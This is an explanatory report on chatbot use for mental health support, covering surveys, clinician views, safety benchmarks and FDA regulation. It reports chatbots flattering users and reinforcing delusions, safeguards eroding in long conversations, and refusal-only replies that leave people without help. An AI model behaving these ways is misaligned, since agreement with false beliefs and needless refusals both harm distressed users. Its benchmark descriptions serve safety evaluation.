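The most common complaints are that replies are generic, that the chatbot doesn't really understand and that it agrees too readily. In the ChatGPT survey, some people found the replies cold and repetitive. One woman said ChatGPT gave her a cold, "official" response and urged her to seek medical help. Such a safety message may be sensible, but someone who has just confided in a chatbot can take it as a rejection. The survey responses date from April 2024, and newer models probably sound less generic.

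Users are also frustrated when chatbots forget context. The 19 users interviewed for *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) were mostly positive, but they wanted chatbots to have a more human-like memory. A woman in the British study said her exchanges with ChatGPT were brief, whereas a therapist gradually puts the pieces together. Better memory also means the company keeps more of what people confide, and several British users wanted to choose what a chatbot remembers.

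A conversation with an AI can feel private because no other person is listening, but the company has a record of it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, does not cover these chats. Courts can subpoena them, and companies may use them to train models, depending on their policies and the user's settings.

To protect their privacy, some participants used temporary chats or chose Claude for its privacy terms. Others did not change their habits, and participants who knew more about the risks were not consistently more careful. One woman reasoned that if the company was going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit from it.

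These studies probably understate how many people stop using chatbots because of such problems. Vecchione's team recruited people who used a chatbot for support at least weekly, and Purohit and Heuer asked about use in the past week. Someone who tried ChatGPT once, disliked it or worried about privacy, and never used it again would not have qualified for either study.

### Who users tell

In RAND's survey, 36.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told someone about it. A friend knew in 28.0% of cases, and a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician knew in 16.4%. The rest, equivalent to about 5 million young Americans, had told nobody. RAND recommends that parents and clinicians ask young people about this use.

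Users who keep quiet about asking a chatbot for advice aren't always hiding a serious problem. Many hardly ever ask and may not have thought it worth mentioning. McBain and colleagues also found no directly comparable data on how many young people tell their parents about seeing a human therapist.

In the Belgian survey, 64% of the members of the public who were in treatment had not told their therapist or counsellor about their chatbot conversations. The rate was 88% among those whose treatment had ended, but many of them may have started using a chatbot only afterwards.

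Embarrassment is probably one reason some people don't tell others that they use AI for support. Some ChatGPT users in Luo's survey felt ashamed of seeking comfort from a program, and one wrote that she "felt like a loser". People who turn to AI to avoid being judged for needing help may also fear being judged for using it. One man in the British study did tell his counsellor, who wasn't very happy about it. He replied that the chatbot had helped when he had nobody else, and that he was still taking his medication and going to counselling.

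Telling someone about their chatbot conversations could also protect users against flattery. A friend who knows both sides of an argument can point out what the chatbot left out, and a therapist can notice when a client is seeking the same reassurance every night.

### Dependence

Dependence on a chatbot means finding it hard to stop or cut down, even when the habit is causing problems. Frequent use alone isn't dependence, since a person may talk to a chatbot every day during a divorce and stop easily once life improves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cautions that heavy use alone can't explain how chatbots affect people. It also cites research on Replika, where dependent users often felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions that they had to look after.

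Some of the people Vecchione's team followed described something close to dependence. Conversations in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. One man who often talked to a chatbot for hours noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut down, and called it an addiction. He had also formed a romantic relationship with a persona he created in ChatGPT. After OpenAI changed the underlying model, he felt the company had "lobotomized" her.

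Some users found it hard to end a conversation because the chatbot kept asking questions. One woman said this encouraged her to overthink situations she could have moved on from sooner. Another felt worse as the questions continued and needed to talk to a human therapist to resolve the problem.

These accounts show that some people are struggling, but we can't tell from 18 volunteers how common that is. Vecchione and colleagues also disclose that they began the study believing current AI governance is inadequate for this kind of use.

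In the Syracuse sample, 5.5% were heavy users, which gives a rough idea of how many people might be at risk. The share among American adults is probably lower, because people in that panel used AI for support unusually often. Some heavy users may be dependent, while others may use a chatbot a lot because they are very distressed and have little other help. Taking the chatbot away from the second group without offering other support could make things worse.

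## How clinicians judge AI services and test their safety

Most clinicians are wary of chatbots but don't reject them. In surveys, many are comfortable with some patients using one, and nearly all worry about other patients doing so. Safety test results support both views. The best models of 2026 almost always react sensibly when a simulated patient is in danger, but many models don't ask enough about the danger. The main tests also stop after 20 turns or fewer, while some people talk to a chatbot for hours.

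### What psychologists hear from patients

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists in April 2026. More than three quarters said their patients discussed AI in therapy, and 39% had talked with patients who used it to diagnose themselves. In addition, 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional, and 33% had patients who used it to help with their treatment. Smaller shares had patients who turned to chatbots for friendship (22%) or an intimate relationship (13%).

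The association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists, but only 6.3% completed the survey. Psychologists whose patients had brought up chatbots may have been more likely to answer, which would raise all these figures.

The percentages are also shares of psychologists, not of patients. For example, 15% of psychologists said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions as they used chatbots. Suppose 100 psychologists each see 50 patients a year, and 15 of the psychologists have one such patient each. That is 15 patients out of 5,000, or 0.3%. The true share could be higher or lower. A psychologist who sees delusions grow alongside chatbot use also can't be sure which came first.

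Some psychologists (36%) said patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

Of the psychologists, 97% agreed that chatbots may reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, and 89% agreed that they may encourage self-harm. Because the statements say "may", someone who thinks this happens once in a million conversations could agree with them. 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain other patients using them, so at least 47% held both views.

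Other surveys found that fewer clinicians knew of patients using AI. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports that 44.6% of 990 respondents had patients who used AI for their mental health. Some respondents were students, who presumably see few patients. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* gives a figure of 33.3% for mental health professionals, from a survey with 97 replies.

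These figures depend on whether clinicians ask patients about chatbot use. Many of the Belgian chatbot users had not told their therapist, so a therapist who never asks will miss them. None of the three percentages measures how many clinicians routinely ask every patient, which would be more useful to know.

### How clinicians use AI themselves

Clinicians mostly use AI for paperwork and for looking things up. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports on more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada who answered a survey in January 2026. 20% used AI to take clinical notes, 12% used it for administrative tasks, and 40% had not used it in their practice. (The association's first announcement, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI*, gave 26% for notes and 16% for administration. It corrected both figures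 in June.)

In Sweden, 30.5% of psychologists and students used generative AI for work daily or weekly, while more than a third had never done so. They most often used it to find information, learn about a subject and check facts. People who used AI in private were much more likely to use it at work (correlation 0.62). Curiosity was a better predictor of whether they intended to use it professionally than the belief that it would help them do their job.

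Many of the clinicians surveyed had little confidence in their own expertise in AI. Swedish respondents rated their digital skills highly but their skills with generative AI lower. Among the North American psychiatrists, only 18% felt very informed about AI, and 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in it. The lack of training matters even for clinicians who never recommend a chatbot to a patient, because anyone who checks facts with one needs to know when it is likely to be wrong.

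Of the psychiatrists, 40% thought AI-assisted treatment was riskier than traditional treatment, and 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective. More than half saw promise in it for anxiety disorders (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%), but 59% said it would not be useful for eating disorders.

### What professional associations advise

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises people not to use chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, but accepts them as an addition to therapy. It argues that many chatbots agree with users too readily, that they can miss body language and tone of voice, and that nobody can predict how they will handle a crisis.

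The advisory recommends that clinicians ask about chatbots even if patients don't mention them, and that clinician and patient agree on how the patient will use one. For instance, a man with social anxiety could use a chatbot to rehearse introducing himself, but he would then have to introduce himself to people. Otherwise, the chatbot could become another way to avoid what he fears.

In 2026 the association added a guide for the public. It suggests asking a chatbot for strategies that match research-backed therapies, asking it to challenge your thinking, and limiting use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or other people. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, the guide also describes chatbots as useful for organising thoughts and preparing for appointments.

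This advice is sensible for someone who is mildly distressed and has a therapist, but it helps other people less. The guide tells users to verify mental health information with a practitioner, but many people use a chatbot because they can't get an appointment with one. And a person who is becoming delusional is probably the least likely to ask a chatbot to challenge their beliefs.

The American Psychiatric Association has put more emphasis on developers. *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) reports that Brooke Trainum, the association's director of practice policy, argued at a meeting that doctors now bear the greatest safety and liability risk and that developers should be accountable for a product before it reaches the market. Her slides for the same meeting, *Patient-Provider Considerations in the Use of Gen AI-Enabled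 Digital Mental Health* (2025), propose a standard "AI facts label" and mandatory clinical involvement where the risk is high. Most of the association's members seem to agree, since 86% of the psychiatrists in its survey supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps.

In its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry asks for rules to stop automated systems from reducing or withholding care that a child needs. It is one of the few professional statements to address institutions substituting AI for human care, as opposed to patients choosing a chatbot themselves.

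Medical associations outside psychology hold similar views. The American Medical Association told Congress in April 2026 that well-designed, purpose-built tools could help people who struggle to get care, but that the lack of safety protocols poses serious risks, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026). In *KI in der Psychiatrie* (2026), the German psychiatric society DGPPN says it considers general-purpose chatbots potentially dangerous for people with mental disorders, but thinks AI built for psychiatry could greatly improve care under certain conditions.

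These associations' members earn a living from human care, which gives the associations a reason to insist on it. The American Psychological Association's website also lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its centre for behavioural science and AI, which could make the association more favourable to AI. Neither interest makes the advice wrong, but it is better to judge it by the evidence than by its source.

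### How to ask a patient about a chatbot

McBain and colleagues urge clinicians to raise the subject of AI use with patients. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* describes a paper in JAMA Psychiatry that gives the same advice and calls these conversations "essential".

In an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, the American psychiatrist Allen Frances suggests asking about the frequency, timing, content, triggers and results of a patient's chatbot use. Frances chaired the task force behind the fourth edition of the DSM, the main US manual of mental disorders. Answers to these questions can separate cases that look the same in a survey. For example, a woman who opens ChatGPT each morning to plan a difficult phone call and then makes the call is using it well. If she opens it at two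 every morning to ask whether her partner still loves her, and needs to ask again the next night, it is probably making her anxiety worse.

If a chatbot seems to be making a patient worse, there is no special treatment. Speakers at a psychiatric conference advised clinicians to treat the underlying condition as usual, reduce or stop the harmful use, and make a safety plan where necessary (HMP Global Learning Network, 2026). They also wanted clinicians to record what the chats were about and how symptoms changed alongside them. These notes would help researchers, because most records now contain nothing about chatbots.

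### How a safety test works

Researchers can't ethically send suicidal patients to an untested chatbot to see what happens. They write fictional patients instead. VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is a good example. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes how its developers checked it:

1. They wrote ten patient profiles. Each had a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a tendency to be more or less open about it.
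2. A language model played each patient and chatted with the chatbot for up to 20 turns.
3. Six clinicians read the transcripts and rated how the chatbot had responded.
4. Other language models rated the same transcripts, so that the researchers could see whether an automated judge agreed with the clinicians.

Three models each played all ten patients, and each patient talked to three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), for a total of 90 conversations. The last step matters because clinicians can read a few hundred transcripts but not the tens of thousands needed to compare many models and retest whenever a company releases a new one.

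All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the American company whose chatbot prototype went through a two-week pilot. A company that sells mental health care has the expertise to write such a test, but it may emphasise what its own product does well.

### What the tests of 2025 found

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), mostly from Stanford University, began by identifying 17 features of good care in ten American and British documents used to train and guide therapists. These features include treating clients equally, not colluding with delusions, not enabling suicidal thoughts and sending a client to hospital when necessary.

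The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, they adapted questions from a national survey of stigma among Americans to test whether models would show prejudice against people with mental health conditions. In the second, they gave models messages from clients with delusions, hallucinations, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also included the features of good care in the instructions to try to get the best possible responses from the models.

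The models, which included GPT-4o, expressed stigma, and some of their replies went against the guidelines, for example by encouraging delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had the same problems, so Moore and colleagues doubted that progress alone would fix them. They concluded that language models should not replace therapists but could help with clinician training and administration. They also warned against using their experiments as a benchmark, since they had tested only part of what a therapist does.

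In a Brown University study of ethical risks, seven trained peer counsellors held practice sessions with language models instructed to use CBT, and three licensed psychologists reviewed simulated chats for breaches of professional standards. The study described 15 kinds of risk, including poor handling of crises, advice that ignored the person's circumstances and empty expressions of empathy. This is a useful list of what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often each problem happens.

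RAND researchers tested whether chatbots' answers to questions about suicide matched clinicians' judgments of risk. Thirteen clinicians first rated the risk of directly answering each of 30 questions, and the researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. For the questions in between, the chatbots' behaviour did not match the clinicians' ratings well. A question of moderate risk might get a direct answer from one chatbot and a refusal from another.

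Companies have since replaced all the models tested in these studies. The studies still matter because later researchers built on their methods and because the results explain much of how clinicians viewed AI in 2025 and 2026.

### How newer models perform

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), the broadest recent test, compared 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations (a model can run with different instructions or settings). Each configuration talked to the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once. The other 40 had no such risk and were included to check how models treat people who are merely unhappy.

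Most models now do well at responding safely to a risk, which was what Moore's team worried about most. Configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 on "clinical judgement", the part of the test that covers this. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96. The average overall score was nearly the same for patients in imminent danger (96.4) as for those at low risk (96.8).

"Risk exploration" was much weaker. It covers whether the model's replies include questions about the person's situation, such as how serious the risk is and what might protect them. Configurations averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Suppose a man mentions that he has been drinking more since his wife left and sometimes thinks everyone would be better off without him. A weak reply expresses sympathy and gives him a helpline number. A better one also includes questions about whether he has thought about ending his life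 and whether anyone is with him tonight. The first reply contains nothing harmful, but without those questions, serious danger could go undetected.

Scholich and colleagues saw the same weakness in 2024 chatbots. The best models have improved, but asking questions still separates good models from poor ones.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for judgement and exploration, at 96.1. The lowest configuration scored 52.4, so a person's choice of chatbot still matters. Price is a poor guide to performance, since some cheap models scored nearly as high as much more expensive ones.

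There are several reasons to be careful with these scores.

The simulated patients may not behave like real ones. Vowels and colleagues compared them with real users of Amanda, the relationship chatbot, and found that the two groups wrote similar messages. But the studies those users came from had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated patients who were not at risk. Whether the simulated suicidal patients write like real ones remains untested.

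GPT-4o, the automated judge, matched the clinicians' agreed rating on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o is more reliable than a clinician, because comparing a rater with the group gives a higher figure than comparing two individuals. Suppose each clinician rates a yes-or-no item correctly 90% of the time. Two of them will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of the time, but one clinician will match a perfect group rating 90% of the time.

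Pairs of clinicians agreed on how severe a suicide risk was only 65.7% of the time. No chatbot can match every clinician's rating when the clinicians disagree with each other.

One of the researchers now works at OpenAI, whose model came first overall. The team keeps its test conversations secret so that companies can't train their models on them. This is an advantage over VERA-MH and a similar test, SIM-VAIL, whose materials are public, but it also makes the scoring harder for outsiders to check.

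### Why a safe model can fail another test

*Beyond Simulations* gives a far less comfortable picture. Its researchers repeated two earlier tests in late 2025 or early 2026, using three versions of GPT-5 and the therapy chatbot Ash. One of the tests sends prompts that try to draw out harmful content, and counts how often the model supplies it:

| Subject of the prompt | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
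|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance use | 9.9% | 31% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 29% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, yet a configuration of GPT-5.2 scored highest on K-Bench for both suicide and self-harm. Both results can be right, because K-Bench's patients talk about their distress, while a prompt that only asks for information gives the model less evidence that anyone is in danger. People at risk may describe their distress or only ask for information, so a chatbot needs to pass both kinds of test.

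The newer versions also did worse than the original GPT-5. Companies adjust a model in many ways between releases, sometimes to make it refuse less often, and these changes can make it less safe. A chatbot may therefore behave differently from when a clinician tried it a few months earlier.

The high rates for eating disorders fit the psychiatrists' scepticism about using AI for these conditions. Diet tips are harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with anorexia, and the model often can't detect whether a user has it.

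Ash, which was built for therapy, did much better than the general-purpose models. The researchers had access to its real conversations, so they probably worked closely with the company. An outside team should repeat the test.

The results may not apply exactly to the apps people use, because researchers often access a model through an API, a connection for software developers. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) points out that a model accessed this way may have different safeguards from the consumer product. For example, ChatGPT's classifiers could make the app safer than the model alone.

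### Where chatbots go wrong

A chatbot can miss a risk that builds up over several messages. A student might mention in separate messages that she has stopped sleeping, dropped her course and given away her cat. Together these are cause for concern, but each could have an innocent explanation, so a classifier that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* cites an earlier study in which models had instructions on how to respond to suicide risk. More than a third of their replies were still inappropriate, mainly because the models considered too little of the conversation.

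Agreement with delusional beliefs is a different problem, because the chatbot may have detected the belief and still agreed with it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that the user and the chatbot can strengthen each other's errors. (*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.) Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him and asks a chatbot whether this is possible. The chatbot replies that his concern is understandable and lists ways they could do it. He is now more certain, and his next message treats the surveillance as fact. The chatbot's next answer is likely to go further, because it is based on a conversation that now contains more support for his belief.

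A friend would probably interrupt this loop by telling him he was wrong, but if he has withdrawn from his friends, nobody does. Dohnány and colleagues found in computer simulations that beliefs can escalate in this way. The simulations don't measure how often this happens to real people. An AI model that challenges false beliefs would weaken or break the loop.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long time might give an answer that goes against its training. The tests barely cover this problem. SIM-VAIL stops after ten turns, and VERA-MH and K-Bench stop after 20, whereas some participants in the diary study by Vecchione and colleagues talked for up to four hours. A chatbot could get a nearly perfect score on K-Bench and still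 fail in a conversation that continues for days.

A chatbot also fails when it refuses to talk, even though refusing looks cautious. If a woman writes that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up, and the chatbot replies only that it can't help and she should call a helpline, she may not tell anyone again. Many people have such thoughts without being in immediate danger, and most clinicians would want to hear more before deciding what to do.

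A safety test that counts only harmful replies will miss unhelpful ones, so a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly. In *Beyond Simulations*, the GPT-5 models gave direct answers in 54% to 68% of their replies to RAND's 30 questions, and Ash answered directly less often. That may be safer for the dangerous questions, but some of the 30 were harmless, such as requests for statistics, and a direct answer would have been fine. Purpose-built chatbots may achieve their low rate of harmful replies by giving more unhelpful ones.

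### Case reports and how often harm happens

Some people have become psychotic (lost touch with reality) during intense use of a chatbot. Fieldhouse (2025), in *Can AI chatbots trigger psychosis?*, reported that researchers had collected at least 17 cases. A few deaths have also led to lawsuits.

Case reports show what can happen, and their details can suggest why. In one, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis developed delusions during long sessions with GPT-4o. She had started using it after 36 hours without sleep, and she was taking a stimulant for ADHD. Lack of sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot may have been one of several causes, or she might have become ill without it.

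Mental illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic often sleeps little, talks a great deal and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available all night, when few other people are. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre has noted that problems can arise in people with no previous illness, but typically in those who use chatbots for hours on end and neglect sleep, food and other people (*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*). Even in these cases, the long hours of use could be a cause of the illness or an early sign of it.

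We know much less about how common this is. Seventeen cases among hundreds of millions of users would make it extremely rare, but most cases are never published. In *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (Boles, 2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients in his clinic after reading the news, but it never came. His experience at one clinic isn't conclusive, but he should have noticed a large epidemic.

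OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be around 560,000 people. Any group of 800 million includes many people who would be psychotic or manic anyway, so the figure doesn't measure harm. To estimate harm, researchers would have to compare how often heavy chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots become ill, and nobody has published such a comparison.

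Most of the professionals in the Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey rejected "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnosis but took the underlying concerns seriously, according to JMIR Publications. The term is vague, which makes cases harder to count. One doctor may use it for any patient whose delusions involve a chatbot, and another only for patients who were well before they used one.

Milder harms are probably far more common. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with mental health conditions. Of those who had used a language model for support, 9% received replies that were dismissive, incorrect or offensive, and more than half found it helpful.

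Human therapy can also make people worse. Eight of the ten professional documents that Moore's team reviewed warn that treatment can do harm if a therapist applies it wrongly, for example after a misdiagnosis. A fair comparison of therapists and AI services would count harms per thousand clients among people who were equally ill to begin with. It would also consider scale, because a bad therapist harms the clients on one caseload and can lose their licence, while a flaw in a popular model can affect millions of conversations before the company fixes it.

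### What developers can do about it

Recent tests give some idea of what helps beyond the training and classifiers that companies already use.

In K-Bench, telling models to behave like a therapist raised the scores of some configurations, mainly low-scoring ones. Letting models reason for longer before they reply made no difference on average. This suggests that models fail to ask about risk for some reason other than the difficulty of the problem. They may have learned that people want comforting replies.

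A developer can also add a separate system that monitors the whole conversation for safety. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* tested such a system on two models. It made them less likely to ignore or underestimate a crisis that emerged over several messages. The open-source model improved more, probably because its own safeguards were weaker. The approach may therefore suit small companies that build apps on open-source models, if they can be persuaded to use it.

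In its advisory, the American Psychological Association asks for design changes to limit users' dependence on chatbots. It says chatbots should seem less human, have a limited memory and encourage users to take breaks, so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship.

The proposal to limit chatbots' memory would make it harder for them to detect that someone is getting worse from one week to the next, and many users already complain that chatbots forget what they have said. One compromise would be to keep a record of risk, such as a past suicide attempt, but not the personal details that make a chatbot feel like a friend. This would raise privacy problems, because the company would hold the information that people most want to protect.

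### The case for chatbots in therapy

Many clinicians who know these failures well still want to use AI. Frances, who finds chatbots "terrifying", expects that therapy combining a human and a chatbot will soon be normal, partly because there are too few clinicians. He cites a World Health Organization estimate of a billion people in need of mental health care and a million clinicians to provide it, or one for every thousand people, a gap that no training programme could close soon.

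His other reason is that patients already consult chatbots between sessions, often without telling their therapist. He would rather make the chatbot part of the treatment. The therapist and patient write instructions for it together, which takes little time and no technical skill. A patient with obsessive worries about illness might instruct it not to reassure her about the same symptom twice and to remind her of the exercise she agreed to do. The instructions would let her and her therapist plan for one of the main dangers of a chatbot, its tendency to agree.

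Frances thinks some people should not use chatbot therapists until the chatbots are much safer, including people with severe mental illness, dementia, addictive tendencies or chronic social isolation. That rule would be hard to apply because isolated people, who have the most reason to talk to a chatbot, have few people to stop them. Frances has a book coming out on the subject. No trial has yet tested his custom instructions.

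Other psychiatrists would first use AI for the work that takes time away from patients. In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, Correll (2026) suggests that an AI avatar could interview patients at home before a visit and score their questionnaires, so that the psychiatrist can spend the appointment on the main problem. A mistake in such an interview is easier to catch than one in AI therapy, because the psychiatrist meets the patient soon afterwards and can ask again.

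In the American survey, 40% of psychologists were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help patients when no professional is available, but only 24% thought patients will one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. Their optimism is mostly about people they can't treat, who have no clinician to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

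## When an AI service counts as a medical device

In the United States, a mental health chatbot needs the FDA's permission only if it counts as a medical device, and that depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a device, while one sold as help with everyday stress can usually go on sale without review, even if both run on the same model and people use them for the same problems. The FDA is not known to have authorised any generative AI product for a mental disorder.

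### The test of intended use

US law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to a disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer that reads "this is not therapy" doesn't settle whether the product is a device.

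Some products meet the definition but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One example is software that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious. Another is software that sends reminders and motivational messages to people recovering from addiction.

Three invented products show how the test works:

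- **Moodmend:** "An AI therapist that treats major depression in adults through daily conversations."
- **Evenday:** "An AI companion for stress and healthy habits. Not a treatment for any condition."
- **Askall:** "An assistant for writing, coding and everyday questions."

If all three run on the same language model, a woman with depression who tells each of them that she can't get out of bed might get the same reply from all three. Moodmend still needs authorisation as a device, because its maker claims to treat a disease. Evenday probably avoids review as a wellness product. Askall makes no health claim, so it is probably not a device, even if many people confide in it.

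Small changes could alter these answers. If Evenday's advertisements quoted a customer who said it had cured her depression, the FDA could treat that as a claim. It might do the same if the app gave every new user the PHQ-9 and started anyone who scored above 10 on a course of CBT for depression, because the design would then contradict the disclaimer. Askall could become a device if its maker advertised it to people with panic disorder.

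### The January 2026 wellness guidance

In January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on general wellness products. To qualify as one, a product must carry only wellness claims and pose a low risk to users' safety. A company can claim that its product helps with relaxation, stress or sleep, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The policy has long allowed some claims that mention illness, such as that tracking sleep and exercise as part of a healthy lifestyle may help people live well with anxiety. The main changes concerned wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, so they did little to clarify how the guidance applies to chatbots.

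The low-risk condition is harder for a chatbot to meet than for a meditation timer. Evenday claims only to help with stress, but some of its users will be suicidal, and a bad reply could contribute to a death. Two speakers disagreed about this at an FDA meeting in November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and that the existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, said the distinction between wellness tools and devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis.

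### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has three main routes to market for devices that need review. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires independent proof that the device is safe and effective. In a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor.

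The FDA's existing rules for therapy software cover non-AI programs used alongside ordinary care. Moodmend is a standalone program that uses AI to generate replies, so it would probably need De Novo classification, the route for new types of device. If the FDA granted it, later chatbots could take the easier 510(k) route by showing that they are substantially equivalent to Moodmend.

Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices on 29 September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. In late October, Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, reported that no chatbot was authorised to diagnose a mental disorder. Moen writes for a company with its own mental health app, but anyone can check the list. The list can lag behind FDA decisions, and the version he checked in September was more than three weeks old.

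The FDA stated in its briefing for the November meeting that none of its authorised AI devices was for mental health uses, but Moen counts six AI tools on the agency's list that help diagnose autism. Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, was more precise at the meeting, where she said that none of the authorised devices involved generative AI for mental health conditions.

The FDA does authorise other kinds of therapy apps. On 30 July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Moen notes that it is not conversational. An app with fixed content is easier to review than a chatbot because patients get the same material that the trial tested, while a chatbot might later write replies that did not appear in its trial.

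### What the advisory committee wanted

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding general-purpose chatbots from the discussion. The FDA then asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. In the scenario, a doctor prescribes it for home use to a patient with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software.

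The panel thought that such a product could shorten waits and help identify patients who need more care. It also worried about missed signs of danger, invented advice, privacy and overuse. The FDA's summary records what members wanted to see before approval:

- a comparison with something better than a waitlist
- as few excluded patients as possible
- measures of how well people function in daily life, in addition to the PHQ-9
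- the rate at which the chatbot misses safety events
- a stepwise evaluation that starts with clinicians overseeing the chatbot

The rate of missed events matters because it can be high even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients become suicidal, and the chatbot misses two of them but makes no other mistakes. It has classified 99.8% of patients correctly but missed 10% of the suicidal patients.

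Neither the Therabot trial nor the Limbic Care trial would meet all these demands. The Therabot trial had only a waitlist for comparison, and the Limbic Care trial excluded people at risk of harming themselves.

A fair comparison is also hard to design. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA wants the control product to match the real one in everything except the therapeutic element. But a sham chatbot that gives polite replies may make people feel better, as ordinary ChatGPT seemed to do in the ChatMind trial.

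After approval, the panel wanted makers to watch for declining performance, overuse and gradual expansion into new uses. The FDA already lets a maker agree in advance on changes it can make without a new application. This works well when the maker can list the changes, but a company that builds on someone else's language model may not know what the next version will do. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, proposed that developers test their products continually while the FDA audits the process. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that keep changing, especially for an agency short of staff. Updates can make a model more harmful, as happened when newer versions of GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than the original.

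The FDA then asked about three versions that people could get without a prescription, and the panel considered all of them much riskier. The first would treat people already diagnosed with depression. Members would consider it only for mild cases, with reliable checks of the diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use. The second would also diagnose depression, which requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts. The panel said current AI could not do this reliably. The third, for several conditions related to sadness, worried members most.

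Jacobson had warned the panel against rules that limit chatbots to one diagnosis or require a prescription. Many people with depression also have anxiety or an eating disorder, and people who can't get a prescription may simply use ChatGPT. The overlap between conditions is a strong argument for a product that covers several of them, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can tell them apart.

For patients aged 21 and under, the panel wanted large trials in that age group, input from specialists, strict limits on use and continuous oversight by clinicians. Members were very uncomfortable with young people using such a chatbot without a prescription or a clinician. They also worried that poorer children would be given a chatbot while other children received care from a person.

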